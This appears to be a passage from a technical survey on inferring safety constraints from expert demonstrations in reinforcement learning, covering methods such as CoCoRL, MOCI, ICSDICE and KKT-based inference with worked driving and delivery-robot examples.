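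$$\mathcal{S}=\Big\{\pi:\ \mu(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\mu(\pi_i),\ \ \lambda_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_i\lambda_i=1\Big\}$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the convex hull of the demonstrations' feature expectations, the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around them. Each flat side of the hull is a linear inequality that serves as a cost function with a threshold. The designer can pass these to any constrained learning algorithm along with a new reward. Building the hull requires only the demonstrators' average feature totals, not a model of how the environment behaves.

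### Three drivers and two features

Let the features be the average number of seconds per trip that a driver spends speeding, $x$, and too close to another car, $y$. Three safe drivers have the totals $(2,6)$, $(5,3)$ and $(1,1)$. Their hull is a triangle:

$$x+y\le 8,\qquad x-2y\le -1,\qquad y-5x\le -4$$

The point $(3.5,4.5)$ is halfway between the first two drivers, so CoCoRL certifies it. It does not certify $(5,6)$, because $5+6$ is more than 8. If the real rules were separate limits of 5 seconds of speeding and 6 seconds of driving too close, $(5,6)$ would be safe. But the same three drivers are also consistent with a joint limit of 8 seconds, which would make $(5,6)$ unsafe.

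No method can certify a policy outside the hull as safe from the same information, because the true constraints could be the sides of the hull itself, which would allow every demonstration but rule out that policy.

CoCoRL does not certify $(0,0)$ either, although that driver never speeds and never gets too close. The method does not assume that lower feature values are safer. The second inequality even requires a driver who speeds for 3 seconds to spend at least 2 seconds too close. A designer who knows that both features can only do harm can fix this by also accepting any policy whose two feature values are both no higher than a certified policy's. This admits $(0,0)$ but still excludes $(5,6)$.

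An extension in the paper's appendix also goes wrong. It assumes that each driver is optimal for some reward that is a weighted sum of the same features, and it marks as unsafe any policy that a driver would have preferred to her own. Any weights that make $(1,1)$ the best of the three drivers make $(0,0)$ better still, so the extension classifies $(0,0)$ as certainly unsafe. But the real driver may have sped for a second to arrive on time, and punctuality is not one of the two features.

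For the delivery robot, let the features be wet steps, outdoor steps and steps on the new surface. If a trip to the post box takes 12 outdoor steps, the hull allows up to 12 outdoor steps and none of the other two kinds. Routes B and C are certified, and B has the higher return. Routes A and D are not certified, because no demonstration includes wet steps or steps on the new surface.

### How many recordings the hull needs

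The designer sees trips, not expected totals, and has to estimate each demonstrator's average from a finite number of them. With $m$ limits, costs between 0 and 1 per step, and a probability of at most $\delta$ that any certified policy exceeds a limit by more than $\epsilon$, each demonstrator must supply about

$$N=\frac{\log(mk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

trips. Consider 200 drivers, four limits, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$. A discounted total can then reach 100, so $\epsilon=1$ corresponds to about 1% of steps. The logarithm is 9.68, and each driver has to make about 48,400 trips, or 9.7 million in all. (The published theorem gives about 1,900 per driver with four features, but its proof leaves out a square when it applies a standard inequality.)

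No human driver will supply that many trips. Lindner and colleagues suggest putting a margin of error around each estimate and certifying only what lies inside every hull consistent with those margins. With few trips per driver, this smaller set can be empty. The designer then needs a further assumption, such as that every recorded trip was individually safe.

A separate bound gives the number of demonstrators that are enough for the hull to include the best safe policy. It applies when the demonstrators are optimal and their rewards and the new reward are linear and come from the same distribution. If the true safe set has 6 corners, about 570 demonstrators are enough for 95% confidence. The number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features, and with 100,000 corners the bound is 29 million demonstrators. With too few demonstrators, the robot stays safe but earns less reward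 than it could.

### Grids and a road junction

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on ten-by-ten grids with 20 goal cells and four limits on visits to 10 other cells. They repeated each test 100 times. CoCoRL stayed within the limits and approached the best safe return as demonstrations accumulated. Three methods that inferred rewards did not stay within them, and one of the three had the demonstrators' true rewards. (Lindner and colleagues also prove that reward inference can't guarantee safety in such problems.)

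A fourth comparison method kept every demonstrated policy and picked the best one for the new reward. On the original grid it matched CoCoRL, even with new goals. It became unsafe when the agent's moves, which had been random 20% of the time, became fully reliable. The old policies then led to different numbers of visits, whereas CoCoRL planned a new policy within the limits.

The second test was a simulated four-way junction. The demonstrators were programs with different destinations and driving preferences, which all had to meet four limits:

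| Event | Largest share of steps |
|---|---|
| Speeding | 20% |
| Too close to another car | 20% |
| Collision | 5% |
| Off the road | 10% |

In one version of the driving task, every demonstrator turned left or right and the learner had to drive straight on. In another, the demonstrators drove among cautious cars and the learner had to drive among aggressive ones. CoCoRL kept violations low in both, and reached high returns with about 200 demonstrations. With fewer demonstrations, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car then stood still before the junction for a return of zero. Policies learned by reward inference usually avoided crashes, since crashing also lowered the reward, but they ignored the speed limit and the distance to other cars. Replaying demonstrations failed when the car had to drive straight on and was unsafe among aggressive drivers. Each result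 is based on only five runs.

Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of expert behaviour can't generalise meaningfully. This is largely true on the original grid, where the features record every visit to every cell and CoCoRL did no better than replaying the demonstrations. The objection is weaker at the junction because many different ways of driving have the same four feature totals.

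But those four totals measured the harmful events directly. Lindner and colleagues left out the car's speed, heading and destination, because showing that these are harmless would take more demonstrations, and more varied ones. The designer had already listed what could go wrong, and the drivers supplied only the limits. This approach would help someone who can name the dangers but can't say how much of each is acceptable, though not someone who has never thought of a particular danger, such as wet floors.

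### Experts who want different things

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, published in May, also start without the rewards, but try to infer them along with the constraint. They assume that the experts fall into $K$ types with different preferences and that one set of forbidden states $C$ applies to all. Nobody labels the recordings by type. The probability of a permitted trajectory $\xi$ is

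$$P(\xi\mid C)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\frac{e^{R_k(\xi)}}{Z_k(C)}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of experts of type $k$, $R_k$ is their reward, and $Z_k(C)$ makes the probabilities for each type add up to 1. The algorithm, MOCI, repeats three steps:

1. Estimate how likely each trajectory is to come from each type. If two types are equally common and a path is 20 times as probable for the first, it belongs to the first with a probability of 95%.
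2. Update each type's share and preferences, giving more weight to the trajectories that probably belong to it.
3. Forbid the unvisited state whose removal makes all the trajectories most probable, and continue until the gain falls below a threshold.

In the test, one type of expert liked to walk on grass and the other on rocks, and neither could enter water. MOCI learned both preferences from ten trajectories of each type and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked some harmless cells that neither type had visited. These false constraints became rarer with more demonstrations and slightly more common on larger grids.

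On a five-by-five grid, MOCI's mean squared error was 0.027, equivalent to less than one wrong cell. The neural-network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* had an error of 0.36, and a maximum-likelihood method derived from Scobee and Sastry's had an error of 0.25, or about six wrong cells. Both of the comparison methods assume a single known reward.

Separating the types contributed little to that result. Shah and colleagues ran MOCI on 50 mixed datasets, once with one type and once with two. The error was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, a difference much smaller than the variation between datasets. MOCI therefore did as well with a single type as it did in the main comparison. The gain over the older methods may come from learning the reward instead of fixing it in advance, though the paper doesn't test this separately. The designer has to choose $K$, and the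 method covers only hard constraints.

### When one demonstration is unsafe

If a reckless driver with the totals $(8,8)$ is added to the three safe ones, CoCoRL now certifies $(5,6)$ as safe, along with everything else inside the larger hull, including the reckless driver's own policy. If the new reward favours speed, the learner may well choose that policy. Many safe drivers do not average out the reckless one, because a hull depends on its most extreme points. Lindner and colleagues list the assumption that all demonstrations are safe among the method's main limitations.

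In the multi-task game, a single bad expert can rule out the correct constraint. If a trainee's deliveries cross the wet floor, step 1 discards the ban on wet floors before the first round, and adding good data cannot restore it. The version that Kim and colleagues ran trains a network to distinguish learners' states from experts', so a few bad recordings might do less damage there, but they did not test this with several tasks. MOCI considers only unvisited states as possible constraints, so one careless visit to a state permanently excludes it.

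A designer can look for the damage by removing one demonstrator at a time and rerunning the method. If the hull shrinks sharply without one driver, or a ban appears only when the trainee is left out, someone should watch the omitted driver's recordings. An unusual driver may still be safe, and her recordings add the most to the hull.

### When the rules differ

Sometimes all the experts act safely but follow different rules. For example, a forklift driver may be allowed to cross a loading bay that is closed to everyone else. A method that assumes one shared constraint will either let a delivery robot cross the bay or be unable to represent the ban.

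Qiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, drop the assumption that all experts follow the same constraint. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, their algorithm models which states and actions are typical of each expert, assigns every trajectory to the expert it fits best, and learns a separate constraint for each group. It therefore learns each constraint from fewer trajectories, perhaps all from a single task, and can again forbid everything that does not appear in them.

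Qiao et al. and Shah et al. also interpret the same difference between experts in opposite ways. If one employee crosses the loading bay and another goes around it, MOCI infers that the bay is open and the second employee prefers the detour. An algorithm that fits separate rules may instead infer that the bay is closed to her. The designer has to ask someone who knows the building's rules which employee the delivery robot should follow.

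## What a learned constraint describes and whether it carries over to new settings

A designer who has inferred a constraint will want to reuse it for a new task or machine, but a reward function may be enough. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older and simpler approach, infers a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. If that reward already penalises whatever the expert avoids, the designer could give it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, without separate cost functions and thresholds.

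### Why an inferred reward can be unsafe

Lindner and colleagues prove that this can fail even if the designer knows the expert's policy exactly. In the earlier example, driving fast earns 10 at a cost of 1, and driving slowly earns 6 at no cost. If the limit on expected cost is raised to 0.3 and the driver makes this choice once per trip, an expert drives fast on 30% of trips.

Without the constraint, this mixture is optimal only if "fast" and "slow" have the same reward. If one had a higher reward, choosing it on every trip would beat the mixture. But if the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including driving fast on every trip, which has a cost of 1.

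The general proof uses the same idea. An unconstrained problem always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but in a constrained problem every optimal policy may have to randomise. In some constrained problems, therefore, any reward that makes the expert's policy optimal also makes some unsafe policies optimal.

Their other result is that a single penalty may not work across several tasks, even when a single constraint does. Suppose that in another task driving fast earns 8 and driving slowly still earns 6, with the same limit on cost. The expert again drives fast on 30% of trips. To make this optimal without a constraint, the designer has to subtract exactly 4 from the reward for driving fast in the original task and exactly 2 in the new one, so no shared penalty works. With a penalty of 3, the learner always drives fast in the original task and incurs more than three times the permitted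 cost. In the new task it never drives fast, and earns 0.6 less per trip than the expert. A constraint that assigns driving fast a cost of 1 and sets the threshold at 0.3 gives the right behaviour in both tasks.

### The case for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

In 2024, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a designer with one task often doesn't need the extra machinery of constraint inference. Many neural-network methods for inferring a constraint solve three nested problems:

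$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)\big]$$

The innermost problem is to find the learner's best policy for the reward $r-\lambda c$. The middle one is to adjust the multiplier $\lambda$, and the outermost is to find the cost function $c$ under which the expert does best relative to the learner.

The cost $c$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ appear only as the product $\lambda c$. If the set of candidate costs includes every positive multiple of each candidate, a search over $c$ alone covers every such product. The designer can then drop the multiplier, which leaves ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that the learner infers only a correction to a known reward.

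A network whose output must lie between 0 and 1, like the one Anwar and colleagues used, does not meet this condition, because doubling an output of 0.8 takes it out of range. Hugessen and colleagues instead use a network with no upper limit on its output and penalise it for assigning a cost to the expert's own steps. The theoretical guarantees for the multi-task game of Kim and colleagues then no longer apply, because they require a bounded set of candidate costs. Hugessen and colleagues argue that large neural networks often fall outside those guarantees anyway.

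Hugessen and colleagues tested the idea on the five simulated robots from the 2022 benchmark, each of which has to stay on one side of a line. A basic version limited the learned cost to a fixed range. An improved version used the penalty on the expert's costs, estimated future reward and future cost with separate networks, and regularly reset the last layer of the policy's network to reduce the influence of early training on the result. They compared both versions with Anwar and colleagues' method, using five training runs and four summary statistics.

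Each version had significantly fewer violations on three of the four statistics. The improved version also earned significantly more reward before its first violation on all four, while the basic version's gains in reward were not always significant. Most of the improvement over the basic version came from the penalty on the expert's costs.

Earlier work had suggested that methods with a multiplier cope better with bad demonstrations. On the half-cheetah, Hugessen and colleagues used datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert's trajectories broke the constraint. Their method and the older one both ended with almost no violations. Their method earned more reward, but the difference was significant only with the 20% dataset.

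These results don't show that the multiplier does harm, because the two methods also trained their policies with different reinforcement learning algorithms. The older method performed poorly when Hugessen and colleagues ran it with their own algorithm, so they could not separate the effect of the multiplier from that of the algorithm. Results also varied widely between runs, and on two of the five robots the confidence intervals overlapped. Hugessen and colleagues conclude only that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can be competitive.

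### When a reward is enough

None of these robots had to mix a harmful action with a harmless one, as the driver does. But an inferred reward can sometimes account for even a mixture. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that receive a bonus for random behaviour, such as the entropy bonus in maximum-entropy methods. They prove that, under mild conditions, the constrained problem then has a single best policy, which is also the only best policy for an unconstrained problem with a suitable penalty.

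With an entropy bonus of weight 1, a learner chooses "fast" with odds of $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the reward for "fast" minus the reward for "slow". A penalty of 4.85 on "fast" lowers $\Delta$ from 4 to −0.85, so the learner drives fast on 30% of trips, and driving fast every time is no longer optimal. The proof that an inferred reward can be unsafe assumes no entropy bonus, so it doesn't apply to the method of Hugessen and colleagues, who train with one.

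Using the same penalty for both tasks still doesn't work. On the task where driving fast earns 8, the right penalty is 2.85. If the designer uses 4.85 on that task, the learner drives fast on only 5% of trips. If the designer uses 2.85 on the original task, the learner drives fast on 76% of trips.

Hard constraints are easier to replace with a penalty. With a threshold of 0, the expert always drives slowly, and without an entropy bonus any penalty above 4 gives the right behaviour on both tasks. The penalty only has to exceed the largest gain from breaking the rule, but this must hold on future tasks too. For example, a penalty of 2.5 per wet step keeps the delivery robot off route A but not off the wet route to the workshop. A cost for wet steps with a threshold of 0 rules out both routes.

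In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off in direct response to Hugessen and colleagues. They compare inferring a separate cost with inferring a correction to the reward. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their bound on the number of samples is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as large for the separate cost, or 10,000 times as large when $\gamma=0.99$.

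A learner needs more data to infer a cost than to infer a reward correction. To infer a cost, it has to estimate whether each action the expert never takes would have earned more than her policy, because only a constraint can explain why she avoids an action that would. A reward correction only has to make her own actions at least as good as the alternatives. Both bounds are upper limits for one simple way of collecting samples, so the true difference may be much smaller.

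The extra data can be worthwhile if the designer plans to reuse the inferred cost. Yue and colleagues prove that an inferred cost stays safe in the critical regions that the old and new environments share. But a change in the task's reward or dynamics can cancel out a reward correction, as the trip to the workshop does.

Hugessen and colleagues, however, point out that the correction equals a cost function up to a scale factor, so the designer can use it as the cost in a new constrained problem and let the algorithm find a new multiplier. They do not recommend reusing it as a fixed penalty. In the driving example without an entropy bonus, the correction learned from the original task gives "fast" a cost of 4. The expert drives fast on 30% of trips, so its average cost is $0.3\times4=1.2$. With 1.2 as the threshold, the learner also drives fast on 30% of trips in the new task, but with the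 usual threshold of 0 for a hard constraint, it would never drive fast.

The designer can infer the cost with the simpler method if they then keep it separate from the reward and take the threshold from the expert. Hugessen and colleagues did not test this kind of transfer experimentally.

### Where failure becomes unavoidable

A separate cost can still be wrong for a different machine. Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs

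$$\frac{v^2}{2b}=\frac{10^2}{2\times5}=10\text{ metres}$$

to stop, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ the deceleration. If the wall is 8 metres away, the car has not hit anything yet, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash.

Control engineers distinguish the failure set from the backward reachable tube. The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as a car touching a wall. The backward reachable tube also includes every state from which the driver can no longer be sure of preventing the harm, whatever she does. For a given speed, this tube extends as far from the wall as the car's stopping distance.

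*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint inference finds the backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the failure set, which contains only the states where failure has already happened.

They first prove that safe demonstrations cannot distinguish between the failure set and the tube. A driver who never hits the wall must also stay out of the tube, because entering it would make hitting the wall unavoidable, and staying out of the tube keeps her from hitting the wall because the tube includes the failure set. The two rules therefore allow exactly the same policies, and the same policies are best under both.

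They then work out which of the two sets an inference algorithm returns. They analyse a single round of an idealised algorithm that knows exactly how often the expert and the learner visit each state. The learner starts with no constraint and has an entropy bonus, so it visits every state at least occasionally. A classifier then learns to distinguish the learner's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state the score

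$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where $\rho$ measures how often each of them visits the state. Inside the tube, the expert's visits are zero, so the score is infinite. Outside the tube, the proof assumes that she also visits every state at least occasionally, so the score is finite. The states with infinite scores are therefore exactly the tube.

### The experiment with two cars

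Qadri and colleagues tested this with agile and sluggish versions of a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle while disturbances pushed it at up to 0.6 units per second in each direction. Both versions roll forwards at 0.6 when the driver does nothing. At full reverse, the agile car backs away at 0.9, fast enough to overcome the disturbance when it faces the obstacle. The sluggish car backs away at only 0.1, so the disturbance can still push it into the obstacle, and it also turns more slowly. Its tube is therefore much larger, even though the obstacle is the same.

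For each car, they trained experts that were given the obstacle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. They ran the multi-task game on these demonstrations. They also computed the true tubes on a grid of eight million states, using a standard numerical method that requires knowing the obstacle and the car's dynamics.

The inferred regions looked similar to the true tubes, with a larger region for the sluggish car. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to places the demonstrations did not cover. They report accuracy scores averaged over three runs, but according to the caption, these compare the inferred regions with the obstacle, not the tubes. The evidence that the regions match the tubes therefore comes mainly from comparing the shapes by eye.

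This may explain why earlier experiments often seemed to recover the true constraint. Many of them used agile systems, which can turn or stop almost instantly, so the tube is hardly larger than the failure set. The delivery robot is similar, since it can stop at the edge of a wet floor.

### How much depends on the ideal expert

The proof assumes that the expert eventually visits every safe state. The employee never visits route C, which is safe but slow, so the classifier gives it an infinite score too.

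Even an expert who behaves as the proof requires would have to supply a lot of data. If she passes through a safe state on one trip in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that the state won't appear in 200 trips. An exact classifier would then mark it as unsafe. In practice, a neural network gives similar states similar scores, which helps it recognize safe states missing from the data but can also make the boundary of the tube less precise.

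Demonstrations of several tasks reduce the problem, because the experts only have to cover the safe states collectively. But there may be safe states that none of them can reach. Suppose the only door to a dry storeroom opens onto the wet floor. A robot already in the storeroom is safe as long as it stays there, so the storeroom is outside the tube. But no expert who avoids wet floors can get in, so the algorithm marks the storeroom as unsafe even with unlimited data. If the company later adds a second door, the robot will still avoid the storeroom.

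The argument also requires a hard constraint. A driver who may drive fast on 30% of trips sometimes enters states the constraint is meant to limit, so their scores are finite. Luck can also make scores finite. The tube is defined for the worst possible disturbance, so a careless driver may enter it and escape because the wind happens to drop.

### From a car to a truck

Suppose the designer learns a limit from the car and installs it in a truck whose brakes slow it by only 2.5 metres per second every second. At 10 metres per second, the truck needs 20 metres to stop, but the learned limit requires only 10. If the truck is 15 metres from an obstacle, a filter that checks only its current speed and distance will let it continue, even though braking immediately would still result in a collision at 5 metres per second. If the filter doesn't brake until the truck is 10 metres away, the truck will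 hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second.

A planner that looks ahead avoids this mistake. If the truck began full braking 15 metres from the obstacle, it would still be moving at 7 metres per second after 10 metres. The remaining 5 metres is the car's stopping distance at that speed, so the truck would enter the car's tube a moment later. A planner that models the truck's own brakes and must keep the truck out of the car's tube until it stops therefore starts braking at least 20 metres from the obstacle.

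Qadri and colleagues consider only planners of this kind, and they worry that a transferred limit will make the planner too cautious. If the designer learns the limit from the truck and gives it to the car, the car has to stay 20 metres away at 10 metres per second when 10 metres would be enough. Qadri and colleagues argue that moving a limit from a moderately agile machine to a less agile one also makes the planner too cautious, because it has to avoid every state from which the new machine would inevitably enter the old tube. In the braking example, though, these states are exactly the truck's own tube, so the truck is no more cautious than it needs to be. The transferred limit may also be impossible for any policy to satisfy.

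Qadri and colleagues compare learning the tube with learning a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can still collect from each state. Both make planning easier because they already include the effects of the machine's dynamics, which is also why they don't transfer easily.

One possible remedy is to record experts with several different machines, infer a constraint from each, and forbid only the states that all the constraints forbid. Qadri and colleagues expect this overlap to approximate the failure set. For braking, however, the car's tube lies inside the truck's, so the overlap is the car's tube and the truck's recordings add nothing. To get closer to the failure set, the designer would need a vehicle that can stop almost instantly, or vehicles that are agile in different ways.

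The other suggested remedy is to describe the constraint with features that don't depend on the machine. If the constraint can depend only on position, a driver who stops one metre from the wall shows that this position is safe. With enough recordings like this, only the wall remains forbidden, and each machine can calculate its own stopping distance. But the designer has to know that the harm does not depend on speed. If crossing a wet floor is safe slowly but not fast, a constraint on position alone cannot express the rule.

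### When the expert's reward carries over

Moving the car driver's skill to the truck also requires knowing what she wants to achieve. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study this problem for a designer who knows the constraints but must infer the reward.

A constraint can make it impossible to determine the reward fully from demonstrations. Suppose the designer knows that the driver may drive fast on at most 30% of trips, and that she maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of weight 1. She drives fast on exactly 30% of trips whenever $\Delta$, the reward for "fast" minus the reward for "slow", is at least −0.85. The true difference is 4, but her recordings would look the same if it were −0.85. If the company raises the limit to 80%, a learner using the true difference drives fast on 80% of trips, while one using −0.85 stays at 30%.

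Even without a constraint, many rewards lead to the same behaviour. For any function $\eta$ that assigns a number to each state, the designer can add

$$\eta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

to the reward without changing which policy is best, because the additions cancel out over an episode apart from a fixed amount. Researchers call this potential shaping. The terms cancel only if the expected next state is the same as in the environment where the designer inferred the reward.

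Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, and $\eta$ is 10 in a lift and 0 elsewhere. In the old building, a certain turn leads to the lift half the time. The inferred reward subtracts $0.9\times0.5\times10=4.5$ for making the turn and adds 10 when the robot leaves the lift one step later. After discounting, that gain is worth 4.5 on average, so the two cancel. In the new building, the same turn always leads to the lift. The inferred reward still subtracts 4.5, but the gain is worth 9, so the turn looks 4.5 points better than it is.

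Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an inferred reward gives the right behaviour for all small changes in the dynamics and all constraint thresholds only if the expert's behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant. This result assumes entropy-like bonuses and some technical conditions. One expert's behaviour never determines the reward this closely if any reward function is possible and there is more than one state.

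The designer can solve the problem by restricting the possible rewards to weighted sums of known features. Let $\Phi$ list the features for every state and action, and let $\Xi$ list all the shaping terms and cost functions. The expert's behaviour then determines the reward exactly if

$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi,\Xi]=\operatorname{rank}\Phi+\operatorname{rank}\Xi$$

The condition is that no nonzero combination of reward features equals a combination of shaping terms and costs. It fails if "drives fast" is both a reward feature and the cost. To check it, the designer has to know both the dynamics and the costs.

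They tested the theory on a grid of 36 cells where two cells gave a reward and two known areas had limits on visits. One set of candidate rewards allowed a separate reward for each of the 20 cells on the edge and met the rank condition. The other allowed one for every cell and did not. The table shows how much the agent lost under the expert's true reward, when the algorithm knew the expert's exact policy:

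| Inference method | Cells that may have a reward | Loss with the original limits | Loss after removing the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the known constraints | 20 | Less than 0.000001 | Less than 0.000001 |
| Uses the known constraints | 36 | Less than 0.000001 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the constraints | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the constraints | 36 | 0.010 | 0.59 |

Ignoring the constraints did little harm when there were 36 possible rewards and the original limits were in place, because the inferred reward could include penalties for the restricted areas. When Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour removed the limits, those penalties remained and the loss rose to 0.59. Failing the rank condition alone caused a loss of only 0.0017, so on this grid including the constraints mattered much more than meeting the condition.

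In practice, a designer has recordings of the expert, not the expert's exact policy. The paper's bound requires about 23,300 trajectories for 36 features with values up to 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Each trajectory must be about 440 steps long if $\gamma=0.99$. This guarantees good performance only with the original dynamics and limits. For transfer to new settings, the paper suggests combining demonstrations from experts who work under different dynamics and constraints. The delivery company could record the employee steering a light robot and a heavy one, on days with different rules about which corridors are open.

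## Inferring constraints without trying unsafe behaviour

Recording the employee is safe, but the usual inference loop also trains a learner that may do anything the current constraint permits, which at first is everything. At the rate from the maximum-likelihood example, the delivery robot's first 100 training trips would include about 88 wet crossings.

These crossings do no harm in a simulator. The simulator doesn't need to include slipping, because the loop only compares where the learner goes with where the expert goes. But the simulator must correctly predict how each action changes the state. Such a simulator is much easier to build for a robot in a corridor than for a patient with sepsis, and no hospital would let a learner try dangerous doses on real patients to find out which ones doctors avoid.

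### Inference from recordings alone

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) proposes ICSDICE, a method that works offline, meaning it never interacts with the environment. It uses two fixed datasets, one of an expert's trajectories and one of trajectories from policies that may break the constraint.

The survey by Liu and colleagues explains the inference. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the share of time, after discounting, that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. A distribution $\rho$ is "superior" if its average reward is higher than the expert's. If the expert earns as much as the constraint allows, every superior distribution must break the constraint somewhere. A simple algorithm therefore finds the superior distributions and gives a cost to at least one state-action pair in each, choosing pairs that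 the expert never used. To find them, ICSDICE solves

$$\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[r(s,a)\big]-\beta\,D(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\text{data}})$$

over the distributions that some policy could produce without using a pair that already has a cost. The divergence $D$ keeps $\rho$ close to the recorded behaviour, because the data say little about anything else. Chou and colleagues reason in the same way when they sample shorter trajectories, but they need a model of how the robot moves, and ICSDICE uses recordings instead.

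Suppose the delivery company has the 950 recorded trips along B and the trainee's 50 along A. A policy that always takes A earns 6, which is more than the employee's 4, so ICSDICE assigns a cost to at least one step on A. Route C earns only 1 and remains allowed. Without the trainee's trips, nothing in the data earns more than 4, so ICSDICE finds no superior distribution and infers no constraint.

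Somebody therefore has to collect the unsafe behaviour before the inference starts. On the benchmark of five simulated robots that Quan and colleagues used, the second dataset has 200,000 steps, and 23% to 74% of them violate the hidden constraint, depending on the robot, which is up to about 148,000 violations. Old hospital records or dashcam footage may already contain such behaviour, but a company with a new machine would have to produce it.

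### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

A well-chosen demonstration also contains evidence about limits that its trajectory touches. Suppose a driver's reward is highest at 20 metres per second, but she drives at 15. Going slightly faster would increase her reward, so if she is choosing well, there must be a limit at 15. If she drove at 20, changing her speed would not increase her reward, so her speed would not be evidence of any limit.

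The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, named after three mathematicians, make this reasoning exact. Let $f$ be the function that gives the next state, and let $c(s,a)\le 0$ mean that an action is permitted. Each time step has a multiplier $\lambda_t$, the price of the constraint at that step, and a multiplier $\nu_t$, which accounts for the effect of each action on later states. The Lagrangian combines them:

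$$L=-\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\sum_t\lambda_t\,c(s_t,a_t)+\sum_t\nu_t\cdot\big(s_{t+1}-f(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Under mild technical conditions, a trajectory can be the best permitted one only if

$$\nabla L=0,\qquad c(s_t,a_t)\le 0,\qquad \lambda_t\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_t\,c(s_t,a_t)=0$$

where the gradient is with respect to all the states and actions. The first condition means that no small change helps once the prices count. The last means that a limit has a price only where the expert is right up against it.

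If the driver's reward is $-(v-20)^2$, it rises by 10 per metre per second when $v=15$. With the limit $v-15\le 0$, the first condition becomes $-10+\lambda=0$, so $\lambda=10$. Raising the limit by 0.1 metres per second would increase her reward by about 1.

Constrained inverse optimal control starts with a demonstrated trajectory and looks for a constraint under which that trajectory satisfies the conditions for optimality. This reverses ordinary optimal control, which solves for the trajectory given the constraint. The method needs little data, but it usually requires a known, smooth formula for the dynamics and a known form for the constraint.

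### One unknown number and learned dynamics

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) removes the first of these requirements by training a neural network to predict the expert's next state. If the designer knows the form of the constraint but not a number in it, such as an obstacle's radius, an optimisation program then finds the number that comes closest to satisfying the KKT conditions.

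The program was tested on four simulated tasks, with one expert trajectory each. It recovered an obstacle's radius exactly for a quadcopter, and estimated a radius of 0.22 instead of 0.20 for a swimming robot. The other two robots had to stay in front of position −3. The program put this limit at −2.98 for the half-cheetah, but at −2.05 for the ant.

Zhang and colleagues link the ant's error to a demonstration that fits the KKT conditions less well. Since the program never forbids a demonstrated state, the ant can't have gone further back than −2.05 in the demonstration, so it never came near the real limit. ICSDICE, given the same form of constraint and extra trajectories, put the limits at −1.23 and, for the ant, −3.99. The two errors for the ant are about the same size, but the KKT limit is too strict, while the ICSDICE limit lets the robot go almost a full unit into the forbidden area.

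An error in the learned dynamics also shifts the answer. If $\hat\psi$ holds the weights of the dynamics network and $z$ holds the recovered number and all the multipliers, then for nearby weights $\psi$

$$\|z(\psi)-z(\hat\psi)\|\ \le\ M\,\|\psi-\hat\psi\|+O\big(\|\psi-\hat\psi\|^2\big)$$

The factor $M$ depends on how sharply the KKT conditions determine the solution. The bound applies only to small errors, and only if each limit is clearly active or clearly inactive. It compares two networks, so it is useful only if some network with similar weights predicts the real machine well. Zhang and colleagues give no value of $M$ for their robots.

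### Imagined improvements

If the form of the constraint is unknown too, a second neural network has to represent it. The KKT conditions are then too weak on their own, because they apply only to states on the expert's trajectories, and all of those are safe. Zhang and colleagues therefore add imagined trajectories. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, works as follows:

1. Train the dynamics network on the expert's transitions, and train a value network $\hat V$ to predict how much reward she still collects from each state.
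2. Take a stretch of 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and make 64 altered versions by adding random noise to the actions.
3. Use the dynamics network to predict where each altered version leads, and where the expert's own actions lead from the same starting state.
4. Keep the altered versions whose predicted return, including the value of the last state, is higher than the expert's.
5. Train the constraint network to give these versions a positive average value, meaning "forbidden", while satisfying the KKT conditions as closely as possible on the demonstrations.

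With $H=24$ steps, the return in step 4 is

$$\hat J=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(s_h,a_h)+\gamma^H\hat V(s_H)$$

The last term is there because a robot could otherwise gain speed for 24 steps and fall over on the next.

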